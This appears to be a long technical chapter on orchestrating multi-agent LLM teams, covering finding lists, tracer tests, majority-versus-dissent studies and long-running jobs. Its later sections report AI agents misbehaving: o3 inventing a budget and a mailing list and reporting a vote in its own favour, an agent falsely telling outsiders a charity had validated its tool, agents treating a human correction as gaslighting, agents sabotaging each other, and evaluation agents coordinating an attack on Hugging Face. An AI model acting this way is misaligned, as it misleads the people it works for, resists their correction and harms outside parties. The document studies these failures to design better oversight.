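Most leads merge worker reports by summarizing them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), which surveys methods for training leads, calls this "lossy and uncalibrated". It found no method in its collection that tracks how uncertain each worker's claim is.

A simple alternative is to make the lead account for every finding before it writes the answer. The harness copies each finding, limit and surprise from the workers' reports into a numbered list. The lead must mark every entry as used or rejected and give a reason. A program then checks that every entry has a decision and that each used entry appears in the answer. Because the harness builds the list, the lead can't leave a finding off it.

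The list should also record the source of each finding. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formal test of whether another report adds evidence. A new report Z adds nothing to the set of reports already received, R, when I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, meaning that someone who has R learns nothing more about the truth, Θ, from Z. Five reports that repeat the lead's sentence about dollars fail this test, even if each comes from a different worker. A source column shows this because all five entries lead back to the same brief. Choosing between findings that really conflict requires separate rules.

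If each entry takes 100 tokens, 50 findings take 5,000, only 2.5% of a 200,000-token window. The reasons take some time to write, and a lead could give empty ones such as "not relevant". Even then, a reviewer can read the rejected entries in a minute, whereas finding an omission in a summary means reading every report again. This design is untested. Mazumder and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which the merging agent must repeat the constraints it received, but they leave testing it to future work.

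### Running a tracer test

A developer can measure these losses in a real team by planting a true fact in one worker's source and tracking whether it reaches the answer. This tracer test differs from the fault-injection test described earlier, which plants a falsehood in the lead's plan to find out whether any agent flags it.

The tracer should matter to the answer and appear in only one place. A label like those in AgentCollabBench is easy for a program to find, but it looks unlike ordinary text and may be treated differently. A plain caveat is more realistic but harder to score, as the disagreement among RI-Bench's readers showed. A caveat with a distinctive number avoids both problems. In the sales job, the German order file could include the note "212 orders from the Munich branch are missing". A program can search for 212, and any honest report of the German total should mention it.

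Suppose the developer runs the job 40 times. The worker's report mentions the 212 orders in 30 runs, and the final answer mentions them in 18 of those. The worker passes on the tracer 75% of the time, and the lead passes it on in 60% of the runs where the worker reported it. With only 30 cases, the lead's true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%, but that is enough to show the merge needs work.

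The place where the tracer disappears points to a remedy:

- If the worker opened the file but didn't report the note, change the brief or the report format.
- If the note is in the report but not in the lead's list, the harness is cutting text or copying it incorrectly.
- If the lead rejected the note, read the reason it gave.
- If the lead marked the note as used but the answer omits it, have a program send the answer back.

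The developer should also plant a harmless detail, such as the name of the software that exported the file. A lead that includes it every time may be copying everything, in which case its high score on the tracer is weak evidence of good judgment.

### Worker 4's report in the sales job

Suppose the lead sends out its original briefs, each with the false sentence about dollars, but now requires the new report format. Worker 4 returns this:

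| Field | Worker 4's entry |
| --- | --- |
| Answer | The ten largest refunds, ranked by the number in the amount column |
| Status | Unresolved |
| Evidence | Refund file, amount and currency columns |
| Limits | Do not use this ranking until the amounts are in one currency |
| Surprises | The brief states that all amounts are in US dollars, but the currency column lists USD, EUR and JPY |
| Gaps | I did not check which currencies the order files use |
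| Full material | Saved table of refunds, with the currency column |

The harness turns the reports into a list for the lead.

| No. | Finding | Source | Lead's decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | US orders total 2 million dollars | Order file for the amount, brief for the currency | Used | Confirmed in dollars by the user |
| 2 | German orders total 1 million dollars | Order file for the amount, brief for the currency | Rejected | The user confirms euros |
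| 3 | Japanese orders total 150 million dollars | Order file for the amount, brief for the currency | Rejected | The user confirms yen |
| 4 | An office desk costs 45,000 | Japanese order file | Used | Supports yen |
| 5 | Refunds are in three currencies | Refund file | Used | Contradicts the brief, so the lead asked the user about every office |

Three workers wrote "dollars" and one reported three currencies, so a lead that counted reports would choose dollars. The source column shows that all three took "dollars" from the same sentence in the lead's own brief, while the other worker got the currencies from a column in a file. The lead asks the user one question, converts the German and Japanese totals, and reaches 4.1 million dollars. It also sends worker 4 back to rank the refunds again.

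The lead might instead reject finding 5 with the reason "applies only to refunds". That would still be a mistake, but the reason is now on record, and it is plainly weak because the same offices produced the orders and the refunds. To keep a weak reason from reaching the user unchecked, the developer can require the lead to cite a file or the user's own words whenever it rejects an entry in the surprises field. Here, neither would support the rejection.

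## Recording and acting on disagreement among workers

A list of findings shows the lead that two workers disagree, but not which of them to believe. The easiest rule is to follow the majority, as many leads in RI-Bench did even when the majority's reviews were generic. The value of that rule depends on how often a lone dissenter is right.

### How often a lone dissenter is right

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, asked three agents 1,754 questions from six public collections, covering subjects such as science, arithmetic and common sense. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are small or old models by current standards. Each agent first answered alone. In two further rounds it read the others' answers, could revise its own, and stated whether and why it had changed its position.

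After the last round, the agents were split two against one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone agent was right on 175 of these (25.5%). A majority vote answered 74.3% of all the questions correctly. A referee that always knew when to side with the lone agent would have reached 84.3%, so resolving the disagreements better could have added at most 10 points.

The dissenter was right in 47% of the splits on CommonsenseQA and 42% on a set of school science questions, but only 14% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Because the rate varies this much by subject, a developer can't assume the 25.5% figure holds for a different kind of task.

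He and colleagues treat the majority as correct in the other 511 splits, which probably overestimates its accuracy. On that assumption, the vote was right in 74.5% of the splits and in about 74% of the remaining questions, nearly all of which should have been unanimous, so unanimous answers would have been no more reliable than split ones. Both sides were probably wrong in some of the splits, since most of the questions allow more than two answers. Switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't reduce accuracy, so the losses reported below may be somewhat overstated.

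### When to overrule the majority

Always siding with the dissenter would have lowered the score by 19 points. He and colleagues instead trained a small classifier, built from decision trees, on 22 features of each debate. These include whether the dissenter held its position throughout, whether it brought new arguments, and how often the agents endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by rating the arguments. The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 1.71 points.

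He and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the whole debate and decide for itself. It overturned 164 majorities, 70 correctly and 94 wrongly, and lost 1.37 points. They attribute the loss to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating agents. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from GPT-4o overturning majorities too readily.

The classifier's 1.71 points are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked a separate cut-off for each collection using the same predictions they then scored. The best single cut-off for all six collections gave 1.08 points. The method also needs past disagreements with known answers to train on, which a new team won't have.

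Such referees can be compared by how often the dissenter must be right for them to help. Among the questions on which either the majority or the dissenter is right, let s be the share on which the dissenter is right. A referee that accepts a share r of the correct dissents and overturns a share l of the correct majorities improves on the majority's answers overall only if rs > l(1 − s), or equivalently s > l/(r + l).

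For GPT-4o, r is 40% and l is about 18%, so GPT-4o helps only if dissenters are right in more than about 32% of these cases, and they were right in 25.5%. It might therefore have been useful on the common-sense questions and harmful on most of the others.

#### Comparing the arguments at the point where they part

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AgentAuditor, that gives the referee less to read. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing into a tree. At each fork, an auditor model reads the steps the branches share and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with the better facts, logic and assumptions.

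In an example about pizzas, one line of reasoning mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes, and another added a person named Kate whom the problem never mentioned. Both errors are easy to miss in a fluent solution, but they stand out next to a line of reasoning without them.

The researchers also trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, arranged so that the number of agents supporting a branch didn't reveal whether it was right.

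| Study | Referee and questions | Correct dissenters rescued | Correct majorities overturned | Gains if s is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | Classifier, six collections | 22% | 2% | 7% |
| | GPT-4o as judge, six collections | 40% | 18% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues | AgentAuditor, school arithmetic | 65% | 3% | 4% |
| | Model as judge, school arithmetic | 7% | 10% | 61% |
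| | AgentAuditor, competition mathematics | 82% | 8% | 9% |
| | Model as judge, competition mathematics | 73% | 17% | 19% |

AgentAuditor also used fewer tokens per question than the judge that read everything (973 against 1,762). Across four team designs and four collections, it beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average. But the agents were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain was smaller with stronger models. On school arithmetic, it was 3 to 4 points with the weakest model and under 1 point with the strongest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when every agent makes the same mistake.

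#### Four methods, one model

*PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) tested more capable models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Four agents ran on the same model but worked differently. One debated with a verifier, one planned in stages, one generated eight candidates and chose among them, and one reasoned step by step. A synthesis agent then read the four answers with their reasons and chose one.

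When a correct answer was outvoted, the synthesis agent still picked it in 41% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33% with Gemini 3 Flash, 30% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% with DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash picked the correct answer in 34% of cases when told to reason before choosing, 29% when told to trust its instinct and 25% when given a neutral instruction. With 170 questions, these differences could be due to chance.

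The paper reports a "net accuracy gain" of about 2.3 points from these rescues, but this is a gross figure, because the paper divides the rescued answers by all 2,500 questions without subtracting any correct majorities that the synthesis agent rejected. The overall result is still encouraging, since the synthesis agent beat the best of the four agents with every model (49.9% against 48.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro).

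Agreement among the four was also weak evidence that they were right. With Gemini 3 Flash, all four gave the same answer to 1,217 questions, but only 53% of those answers were correct.

#### What carries over to a lead and its workers

In all three studies, peers answered short questions with known answers, and every agent saw the same question. Workers under a lead usually have different files. A dissenting worker may be the only one who has opened the file that matters, so the others' votes may be weak evidence about its claim. The others may also have picked up the same error from the lead's brief. Counting votes is therefore less useful in a hierarchy than among peers.

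The percentages shouldn't be generalized, but two lessons probably can be. A lone objection is right often enough to be worth checking, but not often enough to adopt unchecked. A lead that settles disputes by reading the arguments may do worse than one that counts votes, unless it closely examines the exact point in dispute.

### Votes and titles in medical teams

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined disagreements among agents in six existing medical systems. In most of these systems, several doctor agents give opinions and another agent, somewhat like a lead, combines them into a decision. The researchers ran the systems on exam questions, research abstracts and medical images, 14,400 cases in all, and used a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, to search the traces for ten kinds of failure.

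In one case, the radiology agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles, but two others read them as normal, and the synthesis kept the majority view. The auditor found a correct minority view suppressed this way in 5.1% of cases. The denominator includes cases in which no agent held a correct minority view, so the rate among real disagreements must be higher.

The rate was under 4% at the first synthesis and 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. Repeated discussion may make a lead more likely to side with the majority, but several of these systems start another round only when the agents still disagree, so the later rounds also contain the harder cases.

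The opposite mistake, deferring to an agent because of its role, was more common. In another case, two specialists read a pelvic scan correctly, but the lead overruled them in favour of the agent labelled "Radiology", which was wrong. The auditor found decisions resting on a role's authority in 28.8% of cases. A rule to trust the relevant specialist would have corrected the first patient's diagnosis but led to the same error in the second, so in both cases the lead needed to check the image again.

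These rates are approximate. Medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's judgments, half of them flags, across all ten kinds of failure. They confirmed about three quarters of the flags and found six failures that the auditor had missed. Teams running on Gemini 3 Flash suppressed the fewest correct minority views, but the auditor was the same model and may be less likely to flag reasoning like its own.

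### What remains after an agent gives in

An agent may also abandon its dissent before anyone records it. Because He and colleagues counted splits only after two rounds of debate, their 175 correct dissenters exclude any agent that started out right and then joined the majority.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined the internals of models as they switched to other agents' wrong answers. The questions required an intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify the country as Spain, which is never mentioned, before it can answer "Madrid". The agent first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome".

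The researchers then read the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a middle layer of the model into the words it is inclined to produce. They checked whether the unspoken fact was among the 100 top-ranked words, and subtracted the same measurement for an unrelated fact. A score of 0 means no trace beyond chance, and 1 would be a perfect trace. (In practice, agents almost never gave in on capitals. Most of those that did were answering questions about people's birthplaces or universities.)

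| Model | Gave in, own first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Gave in, no first answer | Trace after giving in, answer visible | Trace after giving in, answer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

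Agents that gave in still retained the premise of their original answer. In Llama, the premise was barely detectable while the agent's first answer was visible, but it appeared once the researchers hid that answer. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the premise sometimes brought the original answer back. With the smaller model, this happened in up to 41% of attempts, compared with 8% for an unrelated premise. Strengthening the premise did not bring back the original answer in Gemma or Llama.

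Ni and Zou caution that a premise represented in a model's internal activity is not a belief. When they let copies of each model debate freely, answers inferred from this activity were no more accurate than the stated answers in the first round, for any of the four models.

When a worker gives in to the majority, its message states the majority's answer and doesn't show that it could also have produced a different one. A developer using a commercial model can't read the model's internal activity to find this out, but can store each worker's answer before it hears from the others, which takes little extra effort. If two workers agreed before a discussion and three agree after it, the lead can then ask the third what evidence changed its answer.

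The column for agents with no first answer is especially relevant to a lead, because a worker whose brief contains the lead's conclusion also answers for the first time after hearing what someone else thinks. In three of the four models, agents gave in more often when they had no first answer than when they could see their own earlier one. Workers should therefore give a private first answer before they see the lead's guess or the other workers' answers. Llama gave in less often without a first answer, and the scripted agents were unanimous and repetitive, so the effect is worth testing on the model a team will use.

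### A protocol for disagreements

The steps below run from the first answers to the final output, and the evidence is best for the early ones. None of the five studies above tested a locked log, a required reply or a route to a person, so those steps are proposals.

1. Collect private first answers. The harness puts the question to each worker separately, without the lead's view, and stores what comes back. Three workers on one question cost about three times as many tokens as one, so this is for questions where a mistake would be expensive. It fails when the workers share a blind spot. In Kankariya and Arık's tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, once one agent had failed a question, another was only about a quarter as likely to solve it as it would have been if their failures were independent, despite their different methods.

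2. Let workers object, with evidence. Each worker now sees every distinct answer once, with the sources behind it but not the number of workers who gave it. Yang and colleagues warn that a model choosing between branches may prefer the popular one even when its evidence is weaker. As in the brief, a claim that something is wrong should come with a quoted row or sentence. This step costs another round of calls. Its main danger is a well-argued mistake. Seven of the nine majorities that He and colleagues' classifier wrongly overturned came from science and mathematics questions, where mistaken dissenters argued much as correct ones did.

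3. Keep a log that the lead can't edit. The harness writes down the first answers, the objections, every later change of answer and the lead's own provisional decisions. Agents can add to the log but can't delete from it. Storage costs almost nothing, and the real risk is that nobody reads it. The medical audit gives an indirect reason to record the lead's decisions too. Among cases with a comparison between rounds, 18.5% contained a decision that contradicted an earlier one. In one, the lead took the same study results to support answer A in the first round and answer C in the second. A log makes it easy to spot a reversal that follows no new evidence.

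4. Require a written reply to each objection. The lead answers it like an entry in the list of findings, at a similar cost, but can also mark it undecided. The harness can send back any reply whose only reason is the number of workers or someone's job title. A lead can still write a bad reply. In the medical audit, three specialists chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the lead put this down to terminology. The case also shows that workers should be able to object to the reasoning when they agree with the answer.

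5. Look for a test that would settle the dispute. The two sides should first find the earliest step on which they differ, as AgentAuditor does, and write down which result would favour which side. If dissenters are right about a quarter of the time, as in He and colleagues' splits, a reliable check pays for itself when a wrong answer costs more than about four times as much as the check. A test fails if it rests on the premise in dispute, for example if it adds up the sales again with every amount still in dollars.

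6. Give workers a right to escalate to a person. As with questions about a brief, the harness should carry the dispute past the lead to the user. Good occasions are a dispute that no test can settle, an action that nobody can undo, and answers that scatter completely. When Kankariya and Arık's four agents gave four different answers, one of them was right in 20.7% of cases, but the synthesis agent picked it in only 5.8%, about what a random choice would achieve. The cost is the person's time. At He and colleagues' rate, 39 of every 100 questions would split, which is too many for anyone to judge carefully, so tests have to come first. Since people rubber-stamp too, the question should present both sides' evidence without saying which one the lead prefers.

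7. Put a minority report in the output. It states the dissenting claim, its evidence, how far it would change the result, and what would settle it. Zhu, Gu and colleagues recommend that clinicians see the votes, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions beside a recommendation, though they didn't test whether this improves clinicians' decisions. The report costs a few lines and some of the reader's attention. If it lists every objection, most will be wrong and readers will learn to skip it. It should include only disputes that are still open, or that a person settled by choosing a rule, and only if they affect the result. The log keeps the rest.

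### Assigning an agent to disagree

A team could also appoint a permanent dissenter. This guarantees that one agent argues against the plan, but its objections carry little information because it always objects.

*PoTRE* describes a similar debating agent. A verifier criticises each draft for up to five turns, and the agent gives no answer unless the verifier approves. On Humanity's Last Exam, this agent scored 37.9% with Gemini 3 Flash and 47.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 34.8% and 40.7% for plain step-by-step reasoning. It also made more model calls, which may account for some of the gain.

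On ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 visual puzzles, the result reversed. With Gemini 3 Flash, the debating agent solved 3 puzzles and the plain one solved 28. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they solved 31 and 89. Kankariya and Arık don't isolate the cause, but a likely one is that the verifier can block an answer indefinitely.

He and colleagues told one agent to act as a "Rigorous Auditor" and resist conformity. It was the lone dissenter in six of the nine cases where the classifier wrongly overturned the majority. Nine cases are too few to show that the role was at fault, but they are consistent with the worry that an agent told to hold out will look convincing when it is wrong. Telling agents to attack a claim also doesn't guarantee that they will dissent, since the agents assigned to attack the false OpenSSL claim ended up endorsing it.

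If a team appoints a dissenter, the dissenter should probably be able to raise objections and propose tests but not block the work. Its objections should go through the same log, and its position shouldn't be counted as a vote.

### One large order at the end of the quarter

Suppose the currencies in the sales report are now right and the total is 4.1 million dollars. The quarter ended on 30 June, and it is unclear whether an order from Osaka worth 30 million yen (200,000 dollars) belongs in it. The lead thinks it does, but asks three workers separately without telling them its view.

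Two workers count the order because the order file dates it 28 June. The third has also opened the warehouse file, which shows that the goods left on 2 July, so it puts the order in the next quarter. The harness stores all three answers.

A vote would keep the total at 4.1 million dollars, but the two workers in the majority read the same column of the same file, so their matching answers count as only one piece of evidence. When the workers see the distinct answers, the third objects and quotes the warehouse row, but the other two don't change their answers.

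The lead first replies, "Rejected, because most workers count it." The harness sends this back because it cites only a head count. The lead then replies, "Rejected, because the order file dates the sale 28 June." This cites a source, but the order file doesn't show which date matters. The workers agree on both dates but disagree on an earlier step, whether a sale counts when the customer orders or when the goods ship.

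The third worker proposes a program that will recompute last quarter's total by order date and by shipping date, then compare both results with the published figure. The Osaka order would stay if the order-date total matched and be removed if the shipping-date total matched. The program takes a few seconds and gets 3.8 million dollars both ways, which is also the published figure. No order straddled the start or end of that quarter, so the test can't show which rule to use.

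The worker escalates, and the harness sends the user one question: "An order worth 200,000 dollars was placed on 28 June and shipped on 2 July. Do sales count on the order date or the shipping date?" The rest of the team keeps working on the charts that don't depend on the answer. An hour later, the user replies that sales count on the shipping date.

The lead removes the order, and a program confirms that no other order was placed by 30 June and shipped afterwards. The Japanese total falls to 120 million yen and the overall total to 3.9 million dollars. The report states the figure and adds a note:

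> This total excludes one Osaka order worth 200,000 dollars, placed on 28 June and shipped on 2 July, because you confirmed that sales count when they ship. Two of three workers would have included it. The total by order date is 4.1 million dollars.

If the user hadn't replied before the deadline, the lead would have had to send the report with the dispute still open. A lead in that position should give both totals at the top, explain the rule that makes them differ, and leave the choice to the user.

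## Running a lead agent over days or weeks

Suppose the user likes the sales report and asks the team to update a sales forecast every working day until the end of September. On 1 July, the lead writes "Convert yen at 150 to the dollar" in a shared notes file, which is correct that day. By September a dollar buys only 135 yen, so 120 million yen of sales is worth about 889,000 dollars, but the team still reports 800,000. The worker doing the conversion started that morning and took the rate from the notes, which don't include the date it was written.

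In a long job, a lead's premise can be correct at first and later go out of date, which is less common in a short job. Workers that never dealt with the lead inherit the outdated premise from shared files. Correcting it may also mean revising weeks of forecasts, charts and perhaps stock orders that depend on it.

An agent's memory adds to the problem. AI Digest, a research project that tracks AI capabilities, has run the AI Village since April 2025. There, models from several companies pursue open-ended goals together, each with its own computer and memory file, and talk in a shared group chat. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that an agent decides what to add to its memory file after every 40 actions and condenses the file when it gets too long. During a session, an agent that doubts a memory can check its log of actions. After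 several rounds of condensing, a conclusion remains in the file without the doubts once attached to it, and the agent treats it as settled in the next session.

Keeping more records helps only if agents read them. Kozobarich found that Village agents write guides for newcomers but don't point newcomers to them, and that the agents rediscover lessons they had already written down.

### Anthropic's game-building experiment

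In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. Anthropic tried five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and Mythos Preview) and three prompts:

- The baseline prompt told the agents to form teams and work together.
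- The second prompt prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- The third named one agent as CEO and told the agents that followed to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were inscrutable and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models having poor taste in games and still needing a lot of human direction.

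This is weak evidence about hierarchy. If every game is bad, comparing them can't reveal a modest benefit from having a lead. Anthropic also measured how many pull requests (proposed code changes) each swarm merged and how much the agents worked on each other's files. But it averaged both measures over the three prompts, so there is no figure comparing the CEO prompt with the baseline. Anthropic didn't plant a mistake in the CEO's plan, so the experiment can't show how far one would have spread.

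This suggests that naming a CEO in a prompt won't make up for a model's limitations. The choice of model mattered far more. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because their agents avoided editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5's agents edited the same files and still merged most of their work.

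A CEO running on the same model as its workers may also have little to add. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branches the same name. Workers are unlikely to question the CEO's first idea if it is also theirs.

### Project Vend's CEO

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a longer record of a lead agent at work. Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, when Claudius gave discounts indiscriminately. For the second phase, they moved Claudius to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and gave it a manager, a CEO agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

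The number of discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash approved roughly 89% of requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than a hundred. Some of the requests may have been reasonable, so that rate doesn't prove Cash was approving them without judging them. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. These refunds and credits probably replaced some of the discounts and free items.

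The shop did start to make money, perhaps "in spite of the CEO", as Anthropic puts it. The cause is hard to isolate because Claudius also had better tools by then and Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of haggling.

Cash also failed to catch an illegal contract. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Claudius didn't object, and Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Cash cancelled the deal only after another member of staff told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Cash's approval added little assurance because, as Anthropic notes, the two agents ran on the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots.

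Cash could also be displaced as CEO. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one suggestion. Claudius then confused choosing a name with choosing a CEO and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The people running the project had to put Cash back in charge. Journalists who tested the system in their newsroom also staged what a reporter's account in To Vima calls a "boardroom coup" against Cash. In a system meant to run for months, the harness should record who leads, and messages from agents or customers shouldn't be able to change that record.

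Procedures helped more than the CEO did. Anthropic prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, which made its quotes higher and slower but more realistic. Claudius could also always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before ordering. A separate agent for custom merchandise did well, partly because its role was clearly distinct. More forceful prompts eventually curbed Cash's habit of chatting with Claudius all night about "eternal transcendence". People kept control of the payment interface, so Claudius had to consult someone before buying anything.

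### False beliefs in the AI Village

The Village has better-documented cases of a leading agent's mistake entering other agents' memories. In spring 2025, AI Digest let four agents choose their own goal, and they decided to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. Staff posted the goal on 15 May, and OpenAI's o3 took charge of finding a venue. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a budget, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with a venue before learning that it cost $7,500. After about three weeks, staff told the agents to give up on venues and choose a park.

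o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the list's name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, although several people told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk. The empty file probably made matters worse, because an agent searching the shared storage would find something that appeared to confirm o3's claim.

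The dates are uncertain. AI Digest's timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, was summarised by an AI model and may contain errors. It dates the agents' discussion of the list to day 63 of the Village, in early June. On day 73, a staff member told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the lost sign-ups they remembered, and that they had all then recorded them in memory. The agents eventually accepted that there was no list, and 23 people came to the event on 18 June. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to the list.

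Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that people in the chat urged the agents to hold an election. The agents' own votes were split, and o3 concluded that it should stay on as leader of the event by default. When users also held a public vote, o3 reported a result in its own favour without checking. Sonnet counted the votes and found that 9 of 13 were against o3, which then stepped down. Sonnet could correct this error because the votes were there to count, whereas no agent can check the contents of a missing list.

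A false belief can also spread from an agent that isn't in charge. In late 2025, the charity Heifer International declined to use a benefits-screening tool that the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from the charity, and its memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim, but it still told outsiders that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. AI Digest eventually told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, but a few dozen emails from this project and a later one had already reached people.

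In 2026, AI Digest asked five newer agents to create a leader for themselves by fine-tuning an existing model on their own examples. *AIs finetune their own leader* (Tekofsky, July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a very small model. Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested a larger one, but Opus ignored this and told a third agent, Kimi K2.6, that the group was close to a consensus. The small leader sent a chat message but couldn't use any other tools. On the third day, staff told the agents to use the most capable model they could train, which was another copy of Kimi.

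The new leader directed the others for 20 hours over five days as they built a dashboard of Village activity. They could have voted the leader out at any time, but a directive never to pause left them little opportunity to judge its leadership, and they praised the leader to the end. The dashboard worked and looked roughly correct, although it listed a human staff member among the models. Nothing went badly wrong, but if the leader had chosen a harmful project, the others would have kept working on it in the same way, without pausing and while praising the leader.

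Even a direct correction from a person may fail. Kozobarich describes an incident in which the agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated and interpreted a human's correction as gaslighting. One agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A correction posted in the chat can therefore end up in memory as a disputed opinion alongside the false belief.

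These cases show what can happen but not how often. The Village has only one instance of each model, and Tekofsky warns against treating it as a controlled experiment. She also notes that GPT-5.2 hasn't shown o3's habit of inventing resources. In the few experiments where one agent pursued a Village goal alone, it typically did about as well as the whole group.

Agents can follow each other into serious harm without an appointed lead. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published on 26 August, Anderson reports that some agents justified continuing on the grounds that their peers were taking part. He knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group, though outside investigations were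 still under way. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents, so they may still defer to each other when there is no lead.

### Put a date on every assumption

In a long job, the list of assumptions from the brief should become a file that the harness maintains. Each entry needs a source, a date, a time for the next check and a record of the work that depends on it. The sales forecast might have these entries:

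| Assumption | Source | Entered | Check again | Work that depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 yen to the dollar | Published exchange rate | 1 July | Every Monday | Japanese total, forecast, charts |
| Sales count when they ship | The user's message | 1 July | Start of next quarter | All totals |
| The German file is complete by noon | Lead's inference | 8 July | Before the next forecast | German total, forecast |

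A program can mark an entry as unconfirmed when its check is overdue. When the exchange rate changes, the program can use the last column to find which figures to recompute. If the check ran every Monday, the team would never have more than a week of forecasts to correct.

The harness should copy the relevant entries word for word into each brief. If the lead summarised them, the dates and the label "lead's inference" could disappear, as the doubts did in the Village. When a person corrects an entry, the harness should also replace the false claim in every agent's memory file and record who corrected it.

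### Have a fresh agent remake the plan

The lead wrote the plan and has worked from it for days, so it is likely to miss a premise that has turned out to be wrong. At fixed intervals, the harness should start a new agent and give it the user's original request, the current source files and the list of assumptions, but not the lead's account of its progress. The new agent writes its own plan. If the two plans differ in a way that affects the result, the harness asks the user or runs a test to resolve the difference.

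As with reviewers, a different model of similar ability is probably a better choice than a new session of the lead's own model. The new agent should also be free to delete rules, because long-running teams tend to accumulate them. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which the agents' constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

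A rough calculation can set the interval. Suppose a check costs C hours of the team's time, bad assumptions enter the plan at a rate of λ per hour, and the team must redo all the work it has done since one entered. If a check every T hours always finds the bad assumption, it finds it after T/2 hours on average. Checks and repairs together then take up this share of the team's time:

C/T + λT/2

The share of the team's time spent on checks and repairs is smallest when the interval between checks is T = √(2C/λ), where C is the time one check takes and λ is the rate at which bad assumptions enter. If a check takes half an hour and a bad assumption enters once every 50 hours, the best interval is about 7 hours, or roughly one check per working day, and checks and repairs take up about 14% of the team's time.

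If a check finds a bad assumption only with probability d, the average delay before it is found rises to T(1/d − 1/2), and the best interval between checks becomes √(C/(λ(1/d − 1/2))). When d is 40%, the best interval is about 3.5 hours and the overhead doubles to 28%. A less reliable checker should therefore run more often. The formula probably overstates the repair work, since some of the original work would survive, but it leaves out harm outside the team.

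When the plan changes, the harness should cancel the old briefs before it issues new ones. In another experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A worker still following last week's brief could get into the same kind of conflict with one that has the new plan.

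### Decide in advance when to stop

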